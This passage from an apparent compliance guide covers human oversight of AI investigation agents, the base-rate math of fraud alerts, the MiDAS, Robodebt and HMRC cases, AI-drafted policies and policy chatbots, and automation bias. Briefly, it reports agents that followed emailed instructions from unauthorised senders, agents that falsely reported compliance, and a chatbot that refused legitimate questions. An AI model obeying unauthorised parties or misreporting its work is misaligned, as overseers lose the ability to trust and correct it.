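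If an agent gets each of seven steps right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 70% of the time. In practice, one early mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose the agent confuses the supplier with another company of nearly the same name. It collects the wrong invoices, builds a timeline from them and drafts a finding that fits. A reviewer who sees only the finished report may miss the mistake because all the parts agree.

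Asking for approval after every step would waste much of the time that the agent saves, and people would soon start clicking through. Stops belong where an error would be hard to undo or where the next step depends on human judgment:

- **Before the agent opens anyone's messages**, the investigator approves the allegations, the people and the period.
- **Before the agent contacts anyone or changes anything**, such as inviting a witness or blocking an account, she approves that specific action.
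- **Before anyone drafts findings**, she reviews the main evidence, interviews the accused and reaches her own conclusion.

Between these stops, the agent can search, sort and summarise on its own, as long as it works on copies and saves the result of each step. The company should enforce the stops through the agent's access rights, because an agent may email witnesses despite being told not to, but it can't do so without access to an email account.

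At each stop, the investigator needs the source documents and a list of the searches, including those that found nothing. The agent's account of its work isn't enough, since it may contain the same mistake as the work. If she finds an error, the agent has to repeat every later step that used the faulty result. In the supplier example, correcting the company's name only in the final report would leave the wrong invoices in the timeline.

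## When may an automated alert lead to action against someone?

An automated alert is a good reason to look into something. It is rarely enough to suspend, accuse or report someone, because even good monitoring software raises far more false alarms than correct alerts when misconduct is rare.

### What monitoring software looks for

Companies monitor supplier payments, expense claims, staff messages and logs of who opened which file. The simplest method is a rule, such as one that flags two invoices with the same supplier and amount, or a payment just below the sum that needs a second signature. In the Polish warehouse case, a rule could have flagged invoices with no matching entry in the gate log. Rules are easy to explain, but employees who know them can stay just under the limit.

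Anomaly scoring doesn't need anyone to define misconduct in advance. The software learns what is normal for an employee or a group of similar employees, then scores how far each new event departs from it. The score measures how unusual an event is, not how wrong it is. An accountant who downloads 3,000 files the night before an audit gets a high score, while a salesman who has inflated his mileage every week for six years may get a low one.

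Language models may detect remarks in emails and chats that a keyword search would miss, such as "keep this one between us", but they usually can't distinguish a remark about a bribe from a harmless one.

A language model can also draft the alert narrative, the short account that an analyst reads first. Suppose an employee approves three payments of €9,900 in a week, and payments over €10,000 need a second signature. The model might write that she "split the payments to avoid approval". The records contain only the amounts and dates, and the supplier may charge €9,900 per lorry. A narrative should keep to recorded facts, link each one to its source and list the explanations nobody has checked yet.

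### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose the software checks 100,000 transactions, of which 100 are improper. With 95% sensitivity, it flags 95 of the improper ones. With 98% specificity, it also flags 2% of the 99,900 proper ones, which is 1,998. Of the 2,093 alerts, 95 (about 4.5%) are for improper transactions.

If *p* is the share of all transactions that are improper, the general formula is:

Share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [(sensitivity × *p*) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

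Software that is "98% accurate" can still produce mostly false alerts when proper transactions outnumber improper ones 999 to 1, because the 2% error rate applies to the much larger group. A manager who hears only the accuracy figure may wrongly assume that a flagged employee is almost certainly guilty. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Assumption | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share that are right |
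|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,093 | 95 | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 2,098 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 improper transactions instead of 100 | 2,930 | 950 | 32% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 195 | 95 | 49% |

Even with the best of these figures, about half the alerts are wrong. A buyer who wants fewer false accusations should ask the vendor about the product's specificity and how common misconduct was in the test data. A vendor that tested its product on data in which a third of the transactions were fraudulent will report far better results than the customer will see.

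The alert is still useful. It raises the chance that a given transaction is improper from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22, which easily justifies having someone look at the invoice. If reviewers compare the flagged invoices with delivery records, and this clears 90% of the false alarms while keeping 95% of the real cases, about 200 false alarms and 90 real cases remain. About 31% of the remaining alerts are then correct.

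That improvement depends on the delivery records being a separate source, because checking the same data again tends to reproduce the same mistake. Many alerts about one employee also don't prove much if they share a cause, such as a faulty expense app that made a sales representative submit eleven restaurant bills twice.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*.

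When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. The system had no way of assessing intent, but if someone didn't answer, it recorded that they had deliberately committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even when the person had also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

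MiDAS then issued a notice and, if nobody appealed within 30 days, demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. It could then intercept tax refunds, and the agency also took money from wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not responded to a questionnaire in her online account, received a bill for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

Appealing on time didn't always prevent collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes a man who promptly challenged a bill for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund anyway, then concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

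Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known error rate, 93%, which comes from an early review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. The final rates are lower. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. The cases involved 49,910 people, and the figures exclude findings that people had already appealed.

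So the findings were more reliable when an investigator took part, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. A 44% reversal rate is still terrible. One likely reason is that, as the federal court noted, staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the computer. A person who applies a bad rule to the same records will usually reach the same wrong answer.

Most of the reversals concerned people who had received too much money but had not intended to defraud anyone. Many of the overpayments were themselves doubtful. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a partial count in which 72% of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over three months. If someone worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits, averaging made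 it look as if she had worked while claiming. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so it reversed some only because evidence was missing.

The missing checks were therefore for actual weekly wages and some evidence of intent. CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. But under its plan, an examiner who disagreed with a decision would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier.

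In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the agency that automated systems may not make fraud findings, which need a complete investigation. The agency had switched off automatic findings the month before, but its director still disputed the point, according to the same district court's later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Michigan afterwards banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

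The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million. In 2022, its supreme court ruled that people could seek damages for the denial of a fair process. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Holding individual officials liable proved harder. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

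### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a much larger scale. From 2015 to November 2019, its Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid, as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry, notes that the scheme relied heavily on averaging people's income.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over the whole year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much while on benefits, when she actually earned nothing. Her payslips would have shown the error, but the scheme could raise a debt without them.

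Australia's Robodebt scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A single error rate would be less useful here than in Michigan, because the method was unlawful. A debt the department had calculated only from an average had no proper basis, even if the amount happened to be correct.

The inquiry found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A human reviewer could have asked for the payslips, but only if the rules had let her depart from the averaged income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that people could also appeal and that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued for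 years. A successful appeal cancelled one debt but didn't change the method that produced the others.

The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reported that the inquiry later referred several people for civil or criminal action. A separate investigation found that two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached the public service's code of conduct, according to SBS.

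### Child benefit and the flights people didn't take

In the most recent of these cases, people made the decisions throughout. In August 2025, HMRC, the UK tax authority, began a large search for parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The Home Office compared claimants' names with airline passenger data and sent HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for a long time.

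The data recorded intended journeys, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border could seem never to have returned. One family came under suspicion after their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

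HMRC knew that the travel data were not enough. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the parent still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC moved this check to the end of the process for the full exercise because the experienced staff were not available and it thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. By October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants before asking them for evidence. Many received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

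HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend the payments. That may well keep the suspensions outside the rules on solely automated decisions, but it did little to protect the parents. Staff no longer had to corroborate a match from the travel data by checking payroll records before they suspended payments.

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave parliament the latest results in September. In about 23,700 closed cases, some 14,400 parents were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. These figures give only an approximate error rate. After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, which probably let some ineligible parents pass the check. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

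Early figures can mislead even more. In December 2025, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, because parents with good evidence had cleared their names quickly, but by February the figure was 41%. Marks now reports that almost half of the cases closed since HMRC restarted the exercise were ineligible, and presents this as a sign of better targeting. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases, so the two rates can't yet be compared.

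HMRC also failed to notice an unplanned change in its data. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, while the full exercise covered five years. The share of claimants with a match stayed about the same, so HMRC discovered the change only after the suspensions had begun. A team that monitors only the number of alerts can miss a change like this.

HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October 2025, apologised and repaid eligible parents. It estimates the exercise saved £60 million. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. Under the new process, staff check payroll records first, and parents get a month to reply before any suspension. If they don't reply, they get another month before HMRC considers ending the payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

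A 39% hit rate is excellent for fraud monitoring, almost nine times the 4.5% in the earlier calculation. It easily justified asking these parents a question, but not stopping their money first, since about three in five of them were entitled to it.

### What these cases have to do with AI

None of the three systems resembled a modern language model. The federal court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Australian inquiry described Robodebt as a rigid set of business rules. HMRC's system matched two sets of records. The cases therefore don't show how often AI misjudges an alert.

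But a better model would not have fixed the main problem, which was missing information. No model can work out weekly wages from a quarterly total, or tell from a booking whether the passenger boarded. A language model might make things worse by turning incomplete data into a convincing account of a parent emigrating.

MiDAS also treated a missing reply as proof of intent, although some people had stopped using the online account where the questionnaire was sent. An AI agent that emails an employee and closes the case if she doesn't reply within ten days could make the same mistake while she is on sick leave. Before anyone draws a conclusion from silence, a person should confirm that the message arrived and try another way of reaching her.

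Unlike MiDAS, a language model can read an explanation in the claimant's own words. But its mistakes may depend on small differences in wording, which makes it harder to find everyone they affected. A faulty rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, so an agency that discovers the fault can search for the people it affected.

### How banks divide their alerts

Banks have the most experience with large numbers of alerts because the law requires them to monitor transactions and report suspected money laundering. They commonly sort alerts into three groups.

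Some alerts are closed automatically because reliable data already explain them, such as a second alert about the same transaction, or an alert about a customer who shares a name with a sanctioned person but was born forty years later. For other low-risk alerts, a tested rule or model makes the decision and analysts re-examine a sample. The rest get a full review. An analyst looks for an ordinary explanation, an investigator examines the account's history if the analyst finds none, and a responsible officer decides whether to make a report.

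Supervisors generally let banks decide which alerts belong in which group. Under the manual that American bank examiners use, a bank normally has 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it. That period starts once the bank, after a prompt review, knows or has reason to suspect that something is wrong, not simply when software highlights a transaction. The manual notes that many legitimate transactions look unusual.

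In October 2025, US regulators clarified that federal rules do not require a bank to document a decision not to file a report. Closing an alert therefore takes less work, but banks should still keep some record of it. New York State, for example, requires the banks it supervises to have written procedures on how they investigate alerts, who decides and how they document the decision.

The EU's rules will become clearer on 10 July 2027, when its new anti-money-laundering regulation begins to apply. Banks may use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions about customers. But they need meaningful human intervention before they refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse a one-off transaction or change how closely they check a customer. The regulation does not list closing an alert among these decisions, so it seems to allow a bank to close an alert about a customer automatically.

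The evidence that language models can close alerts safely is still weak. The tests of the credit-card fraud agent described earlier focused on its evidence and reasoning, but a bank also needs to know how many alerts about real fraud such an agent would have closed. Figures on analysts' time savings don't measure this either.

### The case for automatic closure

Having a person read every alert is a limited safeguard, because people who spend their days dismissing false alarms start to miss real cases. In the earlier example, reviewers would see 21 false alarms for every real case, and reading all 2,093 alerts at twenty minutes each would take about 700 hours.

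Suppose a second model closes 60% of the false alarms and wrongly closes 3 of the 95 real cases. Reviewers now have 891 alerts, which take about 300 hours to review, and 10% of them are real cases. If the shorter queue reduces the share of real cases that reviewers miss from 12% to 5%, the team finds about 87 real cases instead of 84. If the improvement is smaller, the team could find fewer than 84. A company should measure the change in reviewers' miss rate before relying on the second model.

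An unread alert can also hurt the person it concerns. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reported on a state audit of the same unemployment agency during the pandemic. The agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS. About 800,000 cases were still open, and the agency had not made payments in nearly 80% of those. These figures don't quite match, since the 27.3% left open would be under 600,000 cases. Still, many people were waiting for money because nobody had dealt with an alert, and automatically closing cases in their favour would have helped the innocent ones.

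The main difference between closing an alert and acting on one is the harm a mistake can do. Wrongly closing an alert means the company misses a case that it may catch later, while wrongly suspending someone immediately harms an innocent person. Automatic closure is also easier to defend for a payment alert than for a hotline report, because a person has already noticed something and taken a risk to report it.

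It is defensible under these conditions:

- The company has tested the closure rule on cases that people investigated properly. Old alerts that tired analysts dismissed in seconds are poor test data.
- The software doesn't close alerts where a single miss could be disastrous, such as a likely sanctions match or a possible threat to someone's safety.
- Closed alerts stay searchable, and a new alert about the same person or supplier brings them back. Five small payments may look harmless separately and form an obvious pattern together.
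- A named person has to approve any change to the data or the threshold, and automatic closure stops if the data change unexpectedly.
- Reviewers regularly examine a random sample of closed alerts without first seeing why the software closed them.

The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, the model closed about 1,200 alerts, including 3 real cases. A random sample of 300 would miss all three about 42% of the time. If the model had closed 10 real cases, the sample would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. One clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the model missed nothing, and the company should combine results over several months.

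### What a person must check before the company acts

A company needs stronger or weaker evidence depending on what it plans to do. An automatic message asking an employee for a missing receipt does little harm if the alert is wrong, as long as the message doesn't accuse her of anything. A person needs to review the four actions below before they take effect, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

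| Action | What the person checks first | What software may do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account, a payment or an employee | Evidence from a separate source, and the person's answer if asking is safe and lawful | Briefly hold one suspicious transaction |
| Remove access to systems | Whether the activity was part of the person's job, and whether someone else used the account | Lock the account temporarily if data or money is leaving at that moment |
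| Call someone to an interview | The original records, and any innocent explanation that the company can rule out without asking | Ask neutrally for a missing document |
| Report someone to an authority | Whether the facts meet the legal test for a report, and whether the draft contains claims that the evidence doesn't support | Collect the records and prepare a draft |

A report to an authority doesn't require proof. In money-laundering cases, reasonable suspicion is often enough, and waiting for certainty could break the law. But the responsible officer has to form that suspicion from the facts, and a high alert score isn't a fact about what the customer did. The officer usually can't ask the customer about it, because telling her about the report may be a crime. Checking the alert against other records is therefore more important, since the customer won't get the chance to correct a mistake.

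Emergency locks need a time limit for human review. If an employee's account suddenly starts copying the customer database to an unknown address, the software should lock the account within seconds. Someone on call should review the lock within an hour and phone the employee, whose password may have been stolen. Until they have spoken, the record should say "unusual transfer", not "data theft by employee", because whoever handles the case next will read that label first. If nobody responds within the hour, the system should alert someone more senior and keep the account locked, because unlocking it could let a thief back in.

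## Who must approve AI-written policies and AI answers about policy?

A policy's owner should approve every AI draft before publication, and a lawyer should check any part that depends on the law. Nobody can approve an AI assistant's answers to employees in the same way, so the company has to control which texts the assistant uses and which questions it may answer.

A wrong alert mostly harms the person it names, whereas a mistake in a policy can mislead everyone who follows it.

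### Tracking changes in the law

Tracking software collects new laws, regulations and official guidance. A language model labels each document by country and subject, extracts the duties, and searches the company's policies for related passages. It then suggests which policies to update.

The typical error is a missed amendment. Amending laws often consist of fragments, such as "in section 14(2), for 'seven days' substitute 'three days'". Those words don't mention hotlines, so a search based on meaning may not connect them to the hotline policy.

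Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine language models with 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents. One task was to put several legal changes in the right order. GPT-5.2 got the order right 66% of the time when given the full documents, but only 31% when a search tool supplied up to ten passages, because the search missed some of the changes.

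Searches also miss rules that are spread over several documents. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) tested search methods on 231 questions about South Korean research funding, most of which a language model had developed from 56 official ones. The best method found every relevant provision for 45.9% of all the questions, 89.6% of those that depended on a single provision, and only 10.5% of the hardest group, which combined conditions with complications such as cross-references between documents. Almost every method did well on American health privacy rules, which have a simpler structure.

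A lawyer should decide whether a flagged change affects the company, using the official text because summaries can be wrong. For example, one law firm's note on California's SB 947 gave the wrong start date. Somebody also has to look for changes that the software didn't flag. The company can list the laws behind each policy and have a lawyer check all of those laws at fixed intervals.

### Drafting and revising a policy

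A model that drafts a policy from the old policy, an instruction and perhaps the new law may cite a law that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the rule. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered Ju and Lee's questions with an ordinary search tool, only 52.6% of the provisions it cited were correct. Their own method, which improved the search and made the model attach each claim to a specific rule, raised this to 65.7%. A lawyer therefore has to look up each cited provision and check that it supports the sentence citing it, not just that it exists.

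The model may also turn "must" into "should", especially if someone asks for a friendlier tone. An employee who breaks the rule can then argue that it was only advice.

A second AI check can help find such changes. Sobhani and colleagues altered facts in statements about the customs rules and asked the models to find the errors. With a search tool, the models flagged 94% of the altered statements on average, but correctly explained what was wrong in only about 58%. They also flagged correct statements. GPT-5.2 caught 96% of the altered statements but was only 84% accurate across all statements, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 16% of the correct ones.

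Ordinary comparison software is more dependable here because it marks every changed word. But if the model has rewritten the whole policy, almost everything is marked and the comparison is of little use. The instructions to the model should therefore limit changes to the clauses that need them.

### Translating a policy

Small words cause some of the worst translation errors. The English "must not" forbids something, but the similar-looking German "müssen nicht" means "do not have to". A good model will usually translate this correctly, but one mistake would turn a ban on accepting cash gifts into permission to accept them.

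Nobody appears to have measured how often current models change a duty when they translate company policies. Until someone does, a person who knows both languages should compare every duty, ban, exception, amount and deadline with the approved original. Translating the text back into English with AI is a weaker check, because the model may correct a mistake and so hide it.

Companies often declare one language version authoritative. That may settle a dispute about meaning, but it would be unfair to discipline a Polish warehouse worker for following the only version she could read.

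### How accurately models answer questions about rules

The most relevant recent test for compliance teams covers the EU's AI Act. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions to eight systems, five of them specialist products or prototypes. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every point the question's author required. In the simpler version of the test, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 63% to 90% across the systems.

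The best specialist system scored 90.3% and GPT-5.5 with a basic document search scored 89.4%, so a specialist product isn't necessarily more accurate. Answers were often incomplete. In one question, a contractor adapted an AI system and used it under its own brand, which gave the contractor the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Most answers didn't cover both sets of duties.

Some of the marking is debatable. The answer key required a clear "no" on whether a tool that removes duplicate information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. Nearly every system failed by saying something like "not necessarily", which is arguably the better answer because a tool that profiles people stays high-risk. The key also reflected the law on 1 May 2026, but new deadlines took effect in July, while the contest was still running, so an assistant could have lost marks for giving the new dates.

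Old versions of a rule are a bigger problem for a policy assistant. This table shows the best score any model achieved on four of Sobhani and colleagues' tasks.

| Type of question | With a search tool | With the right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in one document | 94% | 88% |
| The rule has changed, and the question gives a date | 67% | 75% |
| The date has to be worked out, as in "three years later" | 48% | 68% |
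| The question comes with a wrong version of the rule | 25% | 28% |

These documents are harder than most company policies because they mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, and an answer with the wrong date usually scored nothing. Newer models may also do better. But employees often ask questions like those in the last row. Someone who remembers the old gift limit may ask, "Since the limit is €100, can I accept a €70 dinner?", and the assistant may accept the old limit even when it has been given the current policy.

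AI models also struggle with exceptions to exceptions. *Confidently Wrong (2026)* tested leading models on 225 such scenarios and notes that they are highly accurate on simpler rules. A gift policy can easily become this complex, for example by requiring approval for meals, except at conferences, unless a guest is a public official.

Accuracy can fall much further when the assistant also acts on the policy. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best configuration, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. Some agents followed emailed instructions from someone without the authority to give them, and some reported that they had complied when they hadn't. A company that is satisfied with an assistant's answers should therefore test it again before letting it approve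 gifts or change records.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused because its actual policy excluded applications after travel.

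In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the correct rule on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

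The Air Canada decision came from a tribunal rather than a court, as Business Law Today points out. It also concerned a customer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But an employee could make a similar argument. If she asks the company's assistant about a gift, follows the answer and keeps a screenshot, the company will struggle to justify disciplining her by pointing to a different page that had the right rule.

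### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. In early 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that it gave illegal advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot had said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash.

The city kept the chatbot running and changed the warning on the page. THE CITY (2024) reported that the new text told users to double-check answers through the links and not to treat them as legal advice. A clear warning might help in a dispute like Moffatt's, where the tribunal found that the passenger had no reason to doubt the chatbot. But a warning doesn't correct wrong advice, and a shop owner who has to check every answer against the official page may gain nothing by asking the chatbot first.

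The problems continued for almost two years. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the chatbot how a business should dispose of its rubbish. It replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

The city's technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors found that it had left some questions out of the total. If it had counted every question asked, the rates for August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office's report for that month listed no inconsistent answers, even though the auditors had easily produced some by asking the same question twice.

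In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing the city around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup.

### A draft and an answer

A policy draft stays the same once its owner has approved it, so one careful check covers every employee who later reads it. An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, so approving earlier answers doesn't guarantee that later ones will be good. New York's auditors showed that even identical questions can get different answers.

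If employees ask an assistant 20,000 questions a year and 90% of the answers are fully correct, about 2,000 answers will be wrong or incomplete. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. A large company could afford that, but an employee asking about a dinner invitation would have to wait for an answer, and many people would decide for themselves instead.

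Without an assistant, employees might also guess or ask a colleague, and either could be wrong more than 10% of the time. None of these tests compares the assistants with those alternatives. A company can reasonably let an assistant answer routine questions, but it needs other safeguards in place of individual review.

### What replaces review of each answer

The assistant should answer only from texts that a policy owner has approved, each with a start date, an end date if there is one, and the countries where it applies. The collection should not include old slides, emails or exceptions granted to other employees. *CAGE-1 (2026)*, a framework for evaluating workplace AI agents, describes a leave request where an outdated page and another employee's exception conflict with the current policy. In that case, the agent should follow the current policy and the stricter local rule, and refer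 any request for an exception to a person.

Each answer should show the clause it relies on, with the policy's version and date. The software should copy the clause from the document, because a language model can misquote it. A link alone is too easy to ignore, as Moffatt's case shows. The assistant should always show a rule's exceptions with it, because even an accurate quotation can leave out a second clause that the search missed.

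Compliance staff can write fixed answers to the most common questions and approve them like any other policy text. The software then only has to match each question to the right answer.

Some topics should go to a person:

- **Retaliation.** "My manager cut my shifts after I asked about some invoices" may be a hotline report, even if the employee phrases it as a question about policy. The assistant should give her an approved text about protection and ways to report, but not forward her message without her consent.
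- **Gifts to public officials.** The employee may not realise that a doctor at a state hospital can count as an official. Before it answers any question about giving a gift or a meal, the assistant should ask where the recipient works.
- **Reporting rights.** A wrong answer about whether someone may go to a regulator could silence a witness or cost her legal protection. The assistant should show a text that a lawyer has approved for her country, and offer a confidential contact.

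An assistant that refuses too many questions is useless. New York's chatbot refused legitimate questions about rubbish collection and business licences. Compliance staff should therefore review refused questions as well as answered ones.

They should also regularly read a random sample of conversations, with a larger share from risky topics. The sample size should depend on how rare the errors are. User ratings can't replace this review because too few people leave them. In July and August 2025, people asked New York's chatbot more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 rated the answer.

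The reviewers should see the conversations without names, and line managers shouldn't see them at all. Otherwise a question about how to report a manager could reach that manager.

### Lowering the gift limit from €100 to €50

The company with the Polish warehouse wants to lower its gift limit on 1 March. The policy's owner gives a language model the old text and asks it to change the limit and make the wording friendlier.

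| Old policy | AI draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Employees must not accept | Employees should not accept | Employees must not accept |
| gifts or meals worth more than €100 in total from one supplier in a calendar year | gifts or meals worth more than €50 from a supplier | gifts or meals worth more than €50 in total from one supplier in a calendar year |
| without written approval from Compliance. | without approval from their manager. | without written approval from Compliance. |
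| Gifts to public officials always need written approval in advance. | Gifts to public officials need approval. | Gifts to public officials always need written approval in advance. |

The AI's summary for the approvers reads, "Lowers the gift limit from €100 to €50," but omits that the draft also removes the annual limit. An employee could accept a €45 gift from the same supplier every month, or €540 a year, so the new policy would be looser than the old one. The policy owner finds this by reading the word-by-word comparison of the two versions.

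The draft also includes a claim that the UK Bribery Act requires the €50 limit. The company's lawyer deletes it because the Act sets no fixed limit for gifts. She checks each country's rules on gifts to officials, and whether the German works council must agree to the change. A search finds the old limit in the travel policy, the supplier code and the settings of the expense software.

The lawyer then notices that neither the old policy nor the draft covers gifts accepted before the new annual limit takes effect. Someone who accepted an €80 gift in February would already be over the limit on 1 March. The owner decides that earlier gifts won't count towards it and adds a sentence saying so. Bilingual colleagues check the German and Polish translations, and the owner approves the final text in all three languages. Any later edit, even a grammar correction made by AI, needs new approval.

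On 1 March, the company replaces the old policy in the assistant's collection, along with any fixed answers that mention €100. It keeps the old version in an archive, because that version still applies to gifts from before that date. Compliance staff have already tried these questions on a copy of the assistant that uses the new texts:

| Test question | Correct response |
|---|---|
| May I accept a €70 dinner from a supplier next week? | Not without written approval from Compliance |
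| Since the limit is €100, is a €70 dinner fine? | The same, with a correction of the limit |
| I accepted an €80 gift in February. Did I break the rules? | Show the rule that applied then, and refer the employee to Compliance |
| May I take a buyer from a state hospital to lunch? | Refer the employee to Compliance before she invites anyone |

They ask each question several times, in all three languages and in different words. If any answer is wrong, the assistant replies to all gift questions with the new clause and the name of a person in Compliance until someone fixes the fault.

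## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. In one large experiment, reviewers caught about four in five simple slips but fewer than a third of the errors they had to apply a rule to detect. Reviewers also introduce errors by changing correct answers.

### The two forms of automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls following a system's wrong advice an error of commission, and missing a problem the system did not flag an error of omission. An investigator makes an error of commission if she accepts the label "fraud" on a report that is really about retaliation. If the AI's summary leaves out the colleague's lost shifts and she never looks for them, she makes an error of omission. The paper reviews the research on people before testing language models for the same weakness.

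Even careful people make both errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military and traced both errors to how people divide limited attention. For example, a reviewer with forty cases spends less time on those where the software reports no problem. This is sensible if the software is usually right, but it leads her to miss problems that the software has also missed.

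People can also ignore good advice from an algorithm, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A review process has to guard against this because a reviewer who distrusts the AI may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants saw each figure on the same screen as the original table and the rules, and decided whether it was correct. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

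Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules. One figure was correct, but recognising this took some knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) correctly cites this result as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes effort, but it omits the effect on correct figures and overall accuracy.

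A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Participants with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants took the survey on attitudes.

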